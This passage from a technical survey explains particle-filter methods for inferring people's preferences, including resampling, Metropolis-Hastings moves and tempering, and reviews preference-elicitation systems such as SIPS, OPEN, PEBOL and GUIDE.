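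Their counterexample also applies to hypotheses about human values. Suppose a system holds 1,000 hypotheses that alternate between favouring comfort and favouring speed. The speed hypotheses together have 75% of the weight, and hypotheses of the same kind have equal weight. Each comfort-speed pair then covers exactly two marks, and the marks fall the same way in every pair. Systematic resampling therefore produces 500 hypotheses of each kind half the time, and 1,000 speed hypotheses with no comfort hypotheses the other half.

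| Scheme | Standard deviation of the average $w$, travel assistant | Standard deviation of the share favouring speed, alternating order |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Residual | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| Stratified | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Systematic | 0.037 | 0.250 |

Adding particles does not reduce the last figure. Douc and colleagues report that shuffling the particles before resampling removes the problem in simulation, and they think such cases are rare. But a program that generates its hypotheses in a regular order could produce such a case by accident, so shuffling is a useful precaution, and it takes little computation. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) cites another counterexample, by Gerber and colleagues, in which systematic resampling fails to converge in the usual strong sense. The appeal of systematic resampling is mostly practical.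 Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of particles, as *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* (2016) notes.

### Copies and lost hypotheses

Suppose a set contains 200 distinct hypotheses with equal weights. Multinomial resampling leaves out any one of them with probability $(1-1/200)^{200}$, or about 0.367, so on average about 127 distinct hypotheses remain. A second round leaves about 94 of the original 200, a third leaves 75, and a tenth about 32. These losses are due to chance alone, since no evidence has come in. After about 400 rounds, on average, every particle descends from a single hypothesis.

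Systematic resampling would keep all 200, since each has exactly one mark in its stretch. With unequal weights, it loses hypotheses too. If 100 of the 200 share 90% of the weight, one round of systematic resampling leaves 120 distinct hypotheses on average, and multinomial resampling leaves about 102. Li, Shi and colleagues choose systematic resampling in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* to prevent sample impoverishment. It slows the loss, but no resampling scheme can produce a hypothesis that was not in the old set.

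Duplicate hypotheses matter less when the object being tracked moves. Two copies of a hypothesis about a car's position separate at the next step, because the filter draws a different random acceleration for each. A fixed utility function doesn't move, so two copies of $w=0.9$ stay at 0.9 and receive the same likelihood from every later choice. Motion separates copies only if it is random. The particles of Li and colleagues represent what a robot may currently believe about a person's preferences, and they change as the robot learns. But two identical beliefs get the same update under Bayes' rule, so learning would not separate copies by itself.

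Losing hypotheses can make predictions badly wrong when later evidence favors the ones that were lost. Suppose the assistant has resampled to two copies of $w=0.7$ and three of $w=0.9$, and the person then books the fast train ten times in a row. With the original five hypotheses, $w=0.3$ would have a weight of 0.79, and the assistant would predict a coach next time with probability 0.20. The resampled set has nothing below 0.7, so nearly all the weight goes to $w=0.7$, and the assistant predicts a coach with probability 0.88.

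### Metropolis-Hastings moves

To separate the copies without distorting the posterior, the system proposes a change to each particle and accepts or rejects it at random. From the current hypothesis $U$, draw a candidate $U'$ from a proposal distribution $q(U'\mid U)$, for example by adding a small random number to each parameter. With $D_t$ standing for all choices up to the $t$-th, the Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts the candidate with probability

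$$\alpha(U\to U')=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{P(U')\,P(D_t\mid U')\,q(U\mid U')}{P(U)\,P(D_t\mid U)\,q(U'\mid U)}\right\}$$

and otherwise leaves the particle at $U$. If steps in both directions are equally likely, the two $q$ terms cancel. A better hypothesis is then always accepted, and a worse one sometimes.

This leaves the posterior unchanged. The posterior probability of $U$ times the probability of proposing and accepting $U'$ is, up to a constant, the smaller of $P(U)P(D_t\mid U)q(U'\mid U)$ and $P(U')P(D_t\mid U')q(U\mid U')$. Swapping $U$ and $U'$ doesn't change this product, so if the particles already follow the posterior, as many move from $U$ to $U'$ as move back, on average.

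The argument requires $D_t$ to contain every past choice. Suppose the person has booked nine coaches and then one fast train, and the system proposes moving a particle from $w=0.7$ to $w=0.5$. The train booking is 4.2 times as likely under $w=0.5$, so a test against only the latest choice would always accept the move. All ten bookings together are 0.026 times as likely under $w=0.5$, so the correct rule accepts about one such proposal in forty. Repeated moves tested only against the latest booking would lose the information from the other nine.

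This makes moves computationally intensive. With 2,000 particles, ten moves each and 1,000 past choices, one rejuvenation requires 20 million likelihood evaluations, compared with 2,000 for reweighting on a new choice. Rejuvenating after every one of the 1,000 choices would take about ten billion. The ESS check reduces this considerably, because each new choice tends to change the posterior less than the previous ones did. If the system resamples each time the number of choices doubles, it resamples only ten times and uses about 20 million evaluations in total. When actions have long-run consequences, planning for each proposed hypothesis can take more computation than all the likelihood evaluations together.

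Sometimes the likelihood can be recomputed without going through every past choice. The travel assistant needs only the number of coach and train bookings, because the choice is always the same. In other problems, a move may affect only part of the likelihood. In *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) run all four steps on hypotheses that are causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which. An expert answers questions about pairs of variables, and a move adds, removes, reverses or reweights one link. In their experiments, the likelihood of an answer depends on the link between the two variables, so changing one link does not change the likelihood of most past answers. This may be why they describe the computation in a rejuvenation step as proportional to the number of particles, with no term for the number of past answers. This is rarely possible with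 a utility function, because a new weight on price affects the likelihood of every choice in which prices differed.

Their acceptance rule also leaves out the proposal terms, which is correct only if a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. Reweighting needs only samples from the starting distribution, but the acceptance rule compares that distribution's density at two graphs. A system whose prior exists only as a collection of samples would have to estimate this density before it could move any hypotheses.

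Tiny steps barely move the copies, while large steps mostly land on implausible hypotheses and fail the test. If 30% of proposals pass, 70% of the copies are still in place after one move but only about 3% after ten. Small steps also rarely cross from one peak of the posterior to another. If resampling has eliminated every comfort hypothesis, moves around the speed hypotheses may not recover one in a reasonable time.

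### Bringing in the likelihood gradually

A surprising choice, or a large batch of old choices that arrives all at once, can collapse the weights in a single step. Tempering divides such an update into stages. It uses the intermediate distributions

$$\pi_k(U)\propto P(U)\,P(D\mid U)^{\gamma_k},\qquad 0=\gamma_0<\gamma_1<\dots<\gamma_K=1$$

which lead from the prior to the posterior. At stage $k$ the system multiplies each weight by $P(D\mid U)^{\gamma_k-\gamma_{k-1}}$, resamples if necessary, and moves the particles with a Metropolis-Hastings test for $\pi_k$. It can choose each exponent as it goes, for instance by taking the largest one that keeps the ESS above half of $N$. For a single surprising choice, the starting point is the previous posterior and the exponent applies only to the new likelihood.

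Flattening the likelihood by a fixed power still required exponentially many particles. Tempering avoids this because the particles move between stages, and the last stage uses the full likelihood. In the Gaussian example with 100 dimensions and unit variances, accurate estimates from prior draws needed about $10^{15}$ particles. The standard deviation of the log-likelihood across particles is about 16 at the start and about 6 at the end. If each stage raises the exponent until the log-weights have a standard deviation of 1, about ten stages are enough, and the ESS in each is about 37% of $N$. The number of stages in this example grows only as $\sqrt{d}$.

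The figure assumes that the moves spread the particles properly over each intermediate distribution. With simple random steps, the number of moves needed typically grows in proportion to $d$, so the total work is large but no longer exponential. A posterior with several separate peaks is harder to sample. The early stages are flat enough for particles to travel between the peaks, but once the peaks separate, each peak's share of the particles depends partly on chance in the resampling.

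### Adding noise without a test

Many programs skip the acceptance test and add a small random number to every parameter after resampling, much like mutation in evolutionary algorithms. This is fast, requires no record of past choices, and gets rid of exact copies. But the resulting set represents the posterior for a person whose values drift at random between choices, rather than for one with a fixed utility function.

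The bias is easy to calculate for one parameter with a prior variance of 1, where each choice measures the parameter with an error variance of 1. After 100 choices, the correct standard deviation is 0.10. If the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after every choice, the standard deviation of its estimate stops shrinking at about 0.31. Each choice's influence on the estimate also halves with about every seven later choices. An assistant using this method would keep asking questions that the person had in effect already answered. But if the person's tastes drift at this rate, adding the noise would be correct and the standard algorithm would be overconfident.

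Before adding noise, one common correction pulls every particle towards the average of the set by just enough to keep the overall variance the same. This works well for a posterior with one peak, but if there are two, it gradually fills the gap between them. If each round moves the particles 10% of the way to the average, ten rounds bring the centres of two equal peaks to about 35% of their original distance, and the noise merges them into a single hump. A person who cares about either speed or comfort would then appear to care moderately about both.

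### Proposals that use weights instead of a test

The system can also accept every move and correct for it in the weights. For a move from $U$ to $U'$ as the $t$-th choice arrives, the general formula, which Camara Escudero, in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, gives for any sequence of distributions, multiplies the particle's weight by

$$\frac{P(U')\,P(D_t\mid U')\,L(U\mid U')}{P(U)\,P(D_{t-1}\mid U)\,K(U'\mid U)}$$

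$K$ is the forward proposal, which makes the move, and $L$ is a backward proposal, which gives a probability for the position the particle came from. For example, suppose a coach booking is followed by a fast train booking. A particle that stays at $w=0.7$ has its weight multiplied by 0.119. Now suppose that, away from the ends of the grid, the forward proposal moves particles down one step half the time and the backward proposal moves them up one step half the time. A particle that moves from 0.7 to 0.5 has its weight multiplied by $0.5\times0.5/0.881$, or 0.284. This factor is larger than the one for staying at 0.7, and the resulting weight accounts for both bookings.

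*On sequential Monte Carlo, partial rejection control and approximate Bayesian computation* (2008) calls the choice of backward proposal "essentially arbitrary", but warns that it can strongly affect performance. A poor choice makes the importance weights very uneven. The formula also requires the probabilities $K(U'\mid U)$ and $L(U\mid U')$, which may be impossible to calculate for an elaborate proposal. For example, a program might pick a feature of the latest trip at random, search for a weight on that feature that would explain the booking, and rescale the other feature weights. $K(U'\mid U)$ is then the total probability of all the routes through the program that end at $U'$, and there could be many.

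*SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement by allowing both proposals to be ordinary programs that make random choices. The weight uses the probability of the particular choices made, and the backward program has to supply choices that lead back to the old hypothesis. According to the documentation of a related package on Julia Packages, a directory of software for the Julia programming language, the forward program returns the new hypothesis together with the choices that the backward program would need to recover the old one. SMCP3 calculates the weights automatically, which avoids a hand derivation that is easy to get wrong. It extends earlier work such as *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022), which gives a version of sequential Monte Carlo for proposals whose densities cannot be calculated.

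*SMCP3*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), connects the method with assistants that act cautiously or ask when they are uncertain about what someone wants. Lew and colleagues report better estimates with less computation in 3D object tracking, state-space modelling and data clustering. None of these applications involves inferring a person's values, so the benefit for value learning is plausible but has not been tested directly.

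### Two preference filters from 2026

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) estimates what share of a population would choose each of seven products. Each question offers a subset $q$ of the products. In the model, respondents choose product $i$ from $q$ with probability $\theta_i/\sum_{j\in q}\theta_j$, where $\theta_i$ is the share of product $i$. This is Boltzmann choice with utility $\ln\theta_i$ and $\beta=1$. The filter holds 2,000 particles and reweights and resamples them after every answer, without checking the ESS or moving the particles.

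In simulation, Fukuda and Inoue compared four ways of choosing 100 questions for respondents who sometimes did not answer. With multinomial draws, 100 answers would leave about 39 of the original 2,000 hypotheses even if the answers contained no information, and informative answers would leave fewer. Fukuda and Inoue do not report how many remained.

| Rule for choosing questions | Final squared error |
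|---|---|
| Random | 0.01304 |
| Expected information | 0.01519 |
| Expected information × probability of a response, all 120 questions searched | 0.01192 |
| The same, 80 questions searched | 0.01171 |

The best rule reduced the error by about 10% relative to random questions. Choosing questions by expected information alone did worse than random, possibly because respondents tended to skip the most informative questions. But searching only 80 questions gave a slightly lower error than searching all 120, so differences of this size may partly be noise. The results include no measure of spread across repeated runs.

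All four rules used the same filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the filter loses without the moves. A rough calculation suggests the loss could be substantial. An error of 0.0117 over seven products is about 4 percentage points per product. If the prior was uniform over all possible sets of shares, its typical error was about 12 points, three times as large. With six free parameters, only about one in $3^6 = 729$ prior draws would then be in the plausible region, or about three of the 2,000 particles. Fukuda and Inoue also derive a lower bound on the average error and show that their results stay above it. For seven products and 100 answers, that bound can't exceed 0.0003, so a filter could lose a lot of accuracy and still pass this check.

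*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies a particle filter to design problems with several competing objectives. It models the person's utility as a weighted sum of the objectives and holds 2,048 candidate sets of weights, drawn once from the prior. It resamples when the ESS falls below half the number of particles but never moves them, which Burnat justifies by the speed of the updates. At each step, QUIVER evaluates a design, asks which of two outcomes the person prefers, or asks how much one objective would have to change to make two outcomes equally good. It picks the action with the greatest estimated benefit per unit of cost.

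The experiments used simulated decision-makers with linear utilities, as the filter assumes. Each method had a budget of 500 units. Each evaluation used 5 units, each comparison 1 and each adjustment question 1.15. The 1.15 figure comes from an earlier study of 83 roofing professionals, who needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons. Regret is the utility lost by following the system's recommendation instead of choosing the best possible design. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs.

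| Method | Regret on WFG4 | Regret on WFG9 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations only, equal weights assumed | 2.43 ± 0.12 | 3.77 ± 0.91 |
| Preference questions limited to comparisons | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 3.90 ± 1.5 |
| Preference questions limited to adjustments | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 3.90 ± 1.5 |
| QUIVER | 2.14 ± 0.15 | 2.82 ± 1.4 |

Every method had almost no regret on DTLZ2, an easier benchmark. The 25% reduction on WFG9, which Burnat emphasises, could easily be due to chance, given five runs and standard deviations this large. As in Fukuda and Inoue's simulation, the baselines differ in which actions they take, and none adds moves to the filter.

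Leaving out the move step probably matters little here. WFG4 and WFG9 have three objectives whose weights sum to one, so there are only two free parameters. QUIVER asked an average of 36 preference questions per run, and 2,048 particles spread evenly over two parameters are about 2% of each parameter's range apart, which is fine enough for so little data. The spacing grows to about 15% with four free parameters, as in the five-objective version of DTLZ2, and would be about 47% with ten. Burnat notes that the framework applies to any number of objectives, but with ten or more, a fixed set of particles would have very few near the person's actual weights.

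## Adding hypotheses that were not in the starting set

Reweighting and resampling can only choose among hypotheses the system already has. Metropolis-Hastings moves can produce new parameter values, such as by moving a particle from $w=0.7$ to $w=0.74$, a value missing from the travel assistant's starting grid, but they only change parameters that the utility function already has.

Sometimes there are too many possible hypotheses to list, such as all the reasons someone might have for visiting a particular town. The assistant could evaluate any of these reasons if it came up, so it mainly needs a good source of suggestions. At other times, the person cares about something that no parameter represents. If the assistant scores trips only on price and speed, no value of $w$ can represent a preference for comfort. To add comfort, the assistant must score every trip on it and reconsider what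 the earlier bookings meant.

### Inferring a goal and a plan together

Much of the work on large sets of hypotheses is about goals. A goal is a simple utility hypothesis that gives high value to outcomes where the person achieves it and low value to all others. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a particle filter for goals called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

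Each particle in SIPS holds a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. SIPS models the person as a planner who explores possible future states one at a time, with some randomness, and stops after a random number of them (38 on average, with the settings used in most tests). The person then follows the plan as far as it goes and plans again from there. If the search stopped too early, the plan may lead to a dead end.

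Boltzmann choice treats mistakes as random slips at single steps, whereas SIPS can explain them by limited planning. In one of the test mazes, the agent uses its first key to get closer to a blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys. A particle that combines the goal "blue gem" with a short search predicts this mistake. SIPS also saves computation, because it extends a particle's plan only when the plan runs out or the agent reaches a state outside the plan, so it never has to work out the best behaviour for every goal in advance.

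When the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) resamples its hypotheses and then rejuvenates them with two kinds of Metropolis-Hastings move. The first move proposes a different goal, favouring goals that look close to the agent's current position, and draws a new plan for it. This can bring back a goal that resampling had eliminated. The second keeps the goal but replans from around the time when the hypothesised and observed actions diverged.

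In mazes with three possible goals, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases by the time it had seen three quarters of the actions, and it took 0.86 seconds per action. A Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baseline took 154 seconds and got 33%, chance level, because its planning computation did not converge. On a small taxi problem where full planning was feasible, the baseline outperformed SIPS, 92% to 67%. In a pilot study with eight people, average human judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with a baseline that had seen the full paths in advance.

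The accuracy tests started with ten particles for every goal and used no rejuvenation, so they don't measure how well SIPS recovers lost goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the restriction to a finite set of goals as a limitation.

### Suggesting goals from recent actions

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended SIPS to goals that nobody lists beforehand. The method assumes an observer knows which subgoals tend to occur together, so the observer can guess the whole goal from a completed subgoal. For example, someone who boils water may be making tea.

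Their test was a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word. After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. Propose $N$ new words by completing a partial word on the table, using statistics about which letters follow which.
2. Simulate how the agent would have acted from the beginning if it were spelling each new word, and weight the word accordingly.
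3. Multiply the weights of the old words by the probability of the latest action.
4. Resample the combined set down to $N$ particles, then merge identical words and add up their weights.

Step 2 matters because a plausible completion can be a poor explanation of the actions. If the agent has stacked "ink", the proposal may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, letter statistics alone would still favour "pink", but the action makes it unlikely because the agent would have to remove the T before using the P.

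One hundred people each played eight of sixteen scenarios. They could enter any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, and could add or remove guesses as the tower grew. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the distribution of people's guesses with three models: open-ended SIPS, exact inference over every possible word, and the proposals without inverse planning.

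Their similarity measure is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Open-ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference 0.31, and the proposals alone between 0.30 and 0.32. Comparing one half of the participants with the other half gave 0.44. The advantage of SIPS is modest, and the authors chose its settings, including the best-fitting proposal, to match the same human data. The clearest evidence that people check their guesses against the actions comes from scenarios like the "pink" example, where both people and SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone.

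The table compares speed and accuracy. For exact inference and SIPS, it shows results with the faster of two planning methods. Accuracy is the average probability that a method gave to the true word, and the last column shows how much this varied between runs.

| Method | Particles | Seconds per action | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
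| Open-ended SIPS | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals only | 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

SIPS is surprisingly more accurate than the exact calculation it approximates, probably because its proposals favour words that complete what is already on the table, which suits the scenarios better than the model's own prior does. A higher score here therefore doesn't mean that SIPS came closer to the posterior. Single runs with two particles also vary widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

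The scenario with the word "chump" shows what happens when the proposal rarely suggests the right answer. The early actions pointed to "jump" and "hump", and most people thought of "chump" only at the last step. SIPS with two particles also added it only then. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability earlier, because its hypotheses included every word from the beginning.

### How to weight a new hypothesis

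A proposal that looks at the person's behaviour will tend to suggest hypotheses that fit it. If the system then weighted these hypotheses by their likelihood alone, it would count the same evidence twice. The correct weight is the ordinary importance weight,

$$\omega_{\text{new}}\propto\frac{P(U)\,P(D\mid U)}{Q(U\mid D)}$$

where $Q(U\mid D)$ is the probability that the proposal suggests $U$ after seeing the behaviour $D$. The likelihood must cover all of $D$, including the choices made before the hypothesis joined the set.

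Suppose the hypothesis "this person avoids flying" has a prior probability of 0.02 and predicts the person's choices ten times as well as hypotheses do on average, so its posterior probability is 0.2. After the person takes a long train journey, the proposal distribution draws this hypothesis half the time and otherwise draws from the rest in proportion to their prior. Each particle with this hypothesis has a weight of $10\times0.02/0.5=0.4$ relative to the average. Half of the new particles have this weight, so together they contribute 0.2, which matches the posterior. If the new particles were weighted by likelihood alone, the hypothesis would get a probability of 0.92.

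Old and new weights must also be on the same scale. Resetting every weight to $1/N$ after resampling discards the overall level of the likelihood. The travel assistant's five hypotheses give the first two coach bookings an average likelihood of 0.401. If the assistant resamples at that point, each copy must keep a weight of 0.401 to be comparable with hypotheses added later. A new hypothesis that gave each booking a probability of 0.5 would enter with a weight of 0.25 times its own $P(U)/Q(U\mid D)$.

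Dividing by $Q$ gives rare suggestions very large weights. If a word has a posterior probability of 0.3 but the proposal suggests it once in a thousand draws, it enters with 300 times the average weight. This weighting is correct over many runs, but in a single run with a few particles, the word is usually absent, and when it does appear, it has nearly all the weight.

Even calculating $Q$ can be difficult. The Block Words proposal picks a tower at random and then completes it, so the probability of a word is a sum over all the towers that could lead to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead divide by the probability of the word given the tower that was picked. They describe this as unbiased, but that requires every tower to have some chance of leading to the word. Suppose the proposal picks each of two towers half the time, and only one of them can become the word, with probability 0.2. The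 proposal then generates the word with probability 0.1, but they divide by 0.2, so the word gets half the weight it should.

A similar problem arises with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. They are an attractive source of hypotheses because they can name things people commonly care about. But a language model can describe the same hypothesis in many ways, and $Q$ is the total probability of all those descriptions.

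### Language models that ask about preferences

The simplest approach uses no explicit hypotheses. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model asks the questions and then predicts the person's choices from the transcript. This avoids errors in weighting hypotheses, but it also leaves no weights to inspect. Other systems use a language model for only part of the task. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* by Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), a language model translates a verbal description of an obstacle course into code, and an inverse planner infers which trophy a contestant wants. The description lists the trophies, so the language model never has to suggest a goal.

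*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) uses a language model to choose the dimensions of value. Its system, OPEN, first prompts GPT-4 for ten features that might matter in a given domain, ranked by importance. For news articles, one feature was whether the article discusses science. Each particle is a set of ten weights, and the prior allows more variation in the weights of the features that GPT-4 ranked highest. OPEN then picks the comparison with the greatest expected information, and GPT-4 turns it into a question in plain language.

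After each answer, OPEN reweights the particles, fits a normal distribution to them and draws a new set from it. This replaces Metropolis-Hastings moves and needs no record of past answers. However, a normal distribution has only one peak, so it merges two rival explanations into one. Pulling particles towards their average has the same problem.

In each version of the experiment, about 40 people answered questions for five minutes and then chose one news article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved faster over the conversation than those of versions in which the language model asked the questions, made the predictions or did both. The learned weights also predicted choices better than the participants' own rankings of the features. But OPEN never adds to its ten features. Handa and colleagues note this limitation and suggest that a later system could look for new features when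 its uncertainty increases.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, which avoids a fixed list by having no feature weights. PEBOL keeps a separate belief about how much the person would like each item. At each turn, it selects an item. A language model names an aspect of that item in at most three words, such as "patriotic", and asks whether the person likes that aspect. Another model then estimates, for every item, the probability $p$ that its description implies the stated preference.

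The belief about each item is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the noise parameter), which both start at 1. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the item's expected utility. Each answer adds $p$ to $\alpha$ and $1-p$ to $\beta$, where $p$ is the probability that the item fits the answer. If the person says they like patriotic films and a film fits that description with probability 0.9, its expected utility rises from 0.5 to $1.9/3 \approx 0.63$.

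A new aspect therefore needs no new parameter, and earlier answers still affect every item. But PEBOL treats answers as independent. If it next asks about military themes and the same film again fits with probability 0.9, the film's expected utility rises to 0.70, although the second answer may have added almost no information. Giving the language model a list of past aspects helps prevent outright repetition. In a test with 100 restaurants and simulated users, this list raised one version's score after ten turns from 0.16 to 0.27, where 1 would mean the preferred restaurant always came first. The best system using only a language model scored 0.17.

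### GUIDE and its growing set of dimensions

GUIDE, the Generative Utility Inference and Decision Engine, can add a dimension during the conversation. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, applied it to choosing investment portfolios. Each portfolio has measured features such as risk, volatility and fees, scaled from 0 to 1. A dimension $d$ is a weighted combination of these features, and the utility of portfolio $k$ is a weighted sum over the dimensions:

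$$u_k=\sum_d\tilde{w}_d\,\phi_d(f_k),\qquad \phi_d(f)=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_{d,j}f_j}{\sum_j|\lambda_{d,j}|}$$

Here $f_k$ is the list of features of portfolio $k$, the loading $\lambda_{d,j}$ is how strongly and in which direction feature $j$ affects dimension $d$, and $\tilde{w}_d$ is the investor's normalised weight on dimension $d$. For example, a dimension for safety might have loadings of $-1$ on both risk and volatility. A portfolio with a risk of 0.2 and a volatility of 0.3 then scores $-0.25$, and one with a risk of 0.8 and a volatility of 0.9 scores $-0.85$. GUIDE uses the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=2$, so an investor who cares only about safety would choose the first portfolio over the second with probability 0.77.

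By default, GUIDE holds 200 particles, each with a non-negative weight for every dimension. The prior for each weight is an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero, so an irrelevant dimension can have almost no influence. When the ESS falls below half the number of particles, GUIDE resamples the particles and then rejuvenates them by proposing small random changes to the logarithms of their dimension weights. A Metropolis-Hastings test accepts or rejects each proposed change using a stored log of every answer.

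The conversation begins with a discovery phase of at least two turns, in which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 proposes dimensions based on what the investor has said. A proposal must pass three checks:

- It refers to features that the portfolios actually have.
- It covers a feature, or a direction of a feature, that no existing dimension covers.
- Its features do not work against each other across the portfolios.

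A new dimension gets its prior scale from existing dimensions with similar features. If a proposal fails, GUIDE records the reason, and the language model can propose a better version later.

GUIDE then moves to a calibration phase. At the start, it adds priors from a national survey of investors, and a developer can check and edit these priors. GUIDE can ask the user to compare portfolios or dimensions, or ask about firm rules, such as a maximum level of risk. It picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, after some corrections, such as one for questions that would make the ESS collapse. It keeps looking for new dimensions in the background and returns to discovery if it finds one.

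GUIDE relies on the three checks and a separate confidence score for each dimension, rather than weighting a new dimension by the probability that the language model would propose it. The confidence score rises when the investor confirms that the dimension matters. It also shifts the particle weights towards particles that emphasise well-supported dimensions, so the same answer can count more than once. This is a practical way to grow the model, but the particles are not strictly a sample from a posterior over which dimensions exist.

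### Results with simulated investors

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on a fixed list of 75 portfolios with five simulated investors. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 played each investor, using a hidden utility function to decide its answers. Each investor completed 50 runs of 15 turns. The table shows the average regret of the recommended portfolio.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
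|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, portfolio comparisons only, no survey priors or discovery | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| The same with survey priors | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| The same with survey priors and discovery | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

By turn 5, full GUIDE had less than a tenth of the regret of OPEN or PEBOL. Part of this gap probably comes from the test, because the hidden utility functions were linear in the portfolio features, as GUIDE assumes. OPEN had to use ten yes-or-no features that a language model invented for each run. GUIDE also used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used GPT-5.4-mini. Even the simplest version of GUIDE, with neither survey priors nor discovery, had half of PEBOL's regret at turn 5.

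The comparison between versions of GUIDE gives more evidence about discovery. Survey priors alone made no visible difference, while adding discovery to them reduced regret at turn 5 from 0.237 to 0.042. Tiwari and colleagues credit both components for the good start, but the table supports discovery more strongly. They did not test discovery without the survey priors, so the two may work better together than either would alone.

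As one would expect, discovery also helped most when the investor's concerns were less standard. Tiwari and colleagues measured the share of the initial regret that each version removed per turn until regret reached its lowest point. Discovery raised this share from 1.4% to 24.4% for an investor who cared about sustainability, and from 3.4% to 28.1% for one who wanted geographic breadth. For a conservative retiree, with more standard concerns, the share rose only from 6.3% to 7.5%.

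The full system lost its early advantage. Its average regret rose from 0.038 at turn 5 to 0.081 at turn 15, the same as the version with survey priors but no discovery. The rise was clearest for the aggressive young investor and the conservative retiree. Discovery doesn't seem to be the cause, because the version that combined it with portfolio comparisons alone stayed at 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rise to competition between question types. Late in the conversation, a less familiar type of question can look informative but disturb weights that already fit well. They argue that in real use the system would stop once its recommendations had settled, but the test ran all 15 turns.

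The test shows that GUIDE can find a relevant feature that its starting dimensions left out. But every concern of the simulated investors corresponded to a measured feature of the portfolios, so the test can't show what happens when an investor cares about something that nobody measured. A language model could propose such a concern, but the proposal would fail the first check, leaving GUIDE unable to form a correct hypothesis.

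### Old evidence after a new dimension

Adding a dimension changes how earlier choices should be interpreted, because it offers another explanation for them. Suppose a person has chosen a train over a slower coach five times at the same price. The travel assistant considers two possible weights for speed, 0 and 0.4, with equal prior probability. At $\beta=5$, the person chooses the train with probability 0.5 if speed doesn't matter and 0.881 if it does. After five train bookings, the assistant's posterior probability that speed matters is 94%.

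The assistant now learns that the train is also more comfortable, and adds a weight for comfort, again either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If it recalculates the likelihood of all five bookings under each of the four combinations of weights, the probability that speed matters falls to 72%, and the probability that comfort matters rises to 72%. If it instead attaches a random comfort weight to each existing particle without recalculating, the probabilities stay at 94% for speed and 50% for comfort.

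This affects predictions about the next booking. If a fast but cramped flight and a slow but comfortable sleeper cost the same, the correct calculation gives each a probability of 0.5. The assistant that didn't recalculate gives the flight 0.67, because it has kept all the evidence for speed even though comfort could explain the same bookings.

Recalculation requires a record of what the options were like, including details that seemed irrelevant at the time. A system that stores only its current particles lacks this record. GUIDE has it for portfolio comparisons, because every dimension is a combination of features already on file. In OPEN, each question comes with written examples of the two options, so a later version could keep these texts and have a language model score them on a new feature. Statements in the person's own words also need to be scored again. GUIDE's language model scores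 each statement on the dimensions that exist when the investor makes it, so the statement provides no evidence about a later dimension until the model rescores it.

Tiwari and colleagues do not describe recalculating the particle weights when GUIDE adds a dimension. They do say that GUIDE replays the stored answers whenever it rejuvenates the particles, which would gradually correct the error if the replay includes the new dimension. But GUIDE rejuvenates the particles only when the ESS is low, and attaching a new parameter to each particle does not change the weights or, therefore, the ESS. GUIDE could make several recommendations before the correction begins, and a few small random changes to the particles may not complete it.

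Even answers unrelated to the new dimension can need their likelihoods recalculated. GUIDE normalises the dimension weights each time it computes a utility. If this means dividing by their total, adding a dimension reduces the influence of the existing ones on the utility. Tiwari and colleagues say that, because of the normalisation, a new dimension never dilutes the existing ones, but this would then be true only of the stored weights. Suppose a particle has equal weights on two dimensions, and two portfolios differ by 0.6 on the first dimension and are equal on the second. The particle gives the better portfolio a probability of 0.65. After GUIDE adds a third dimension with the same weight, on which the two portfolios are equal, the probability falls to 0.60. Ten such choices of the better portfolio would then be about half as likely under this particle as before.

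## Rejecting hypotheses that predict badly

A set that only gains hypotheses becomes slower and slower to update, so the system also has to drop some. People call this "rejection", but the word covers three different operations:

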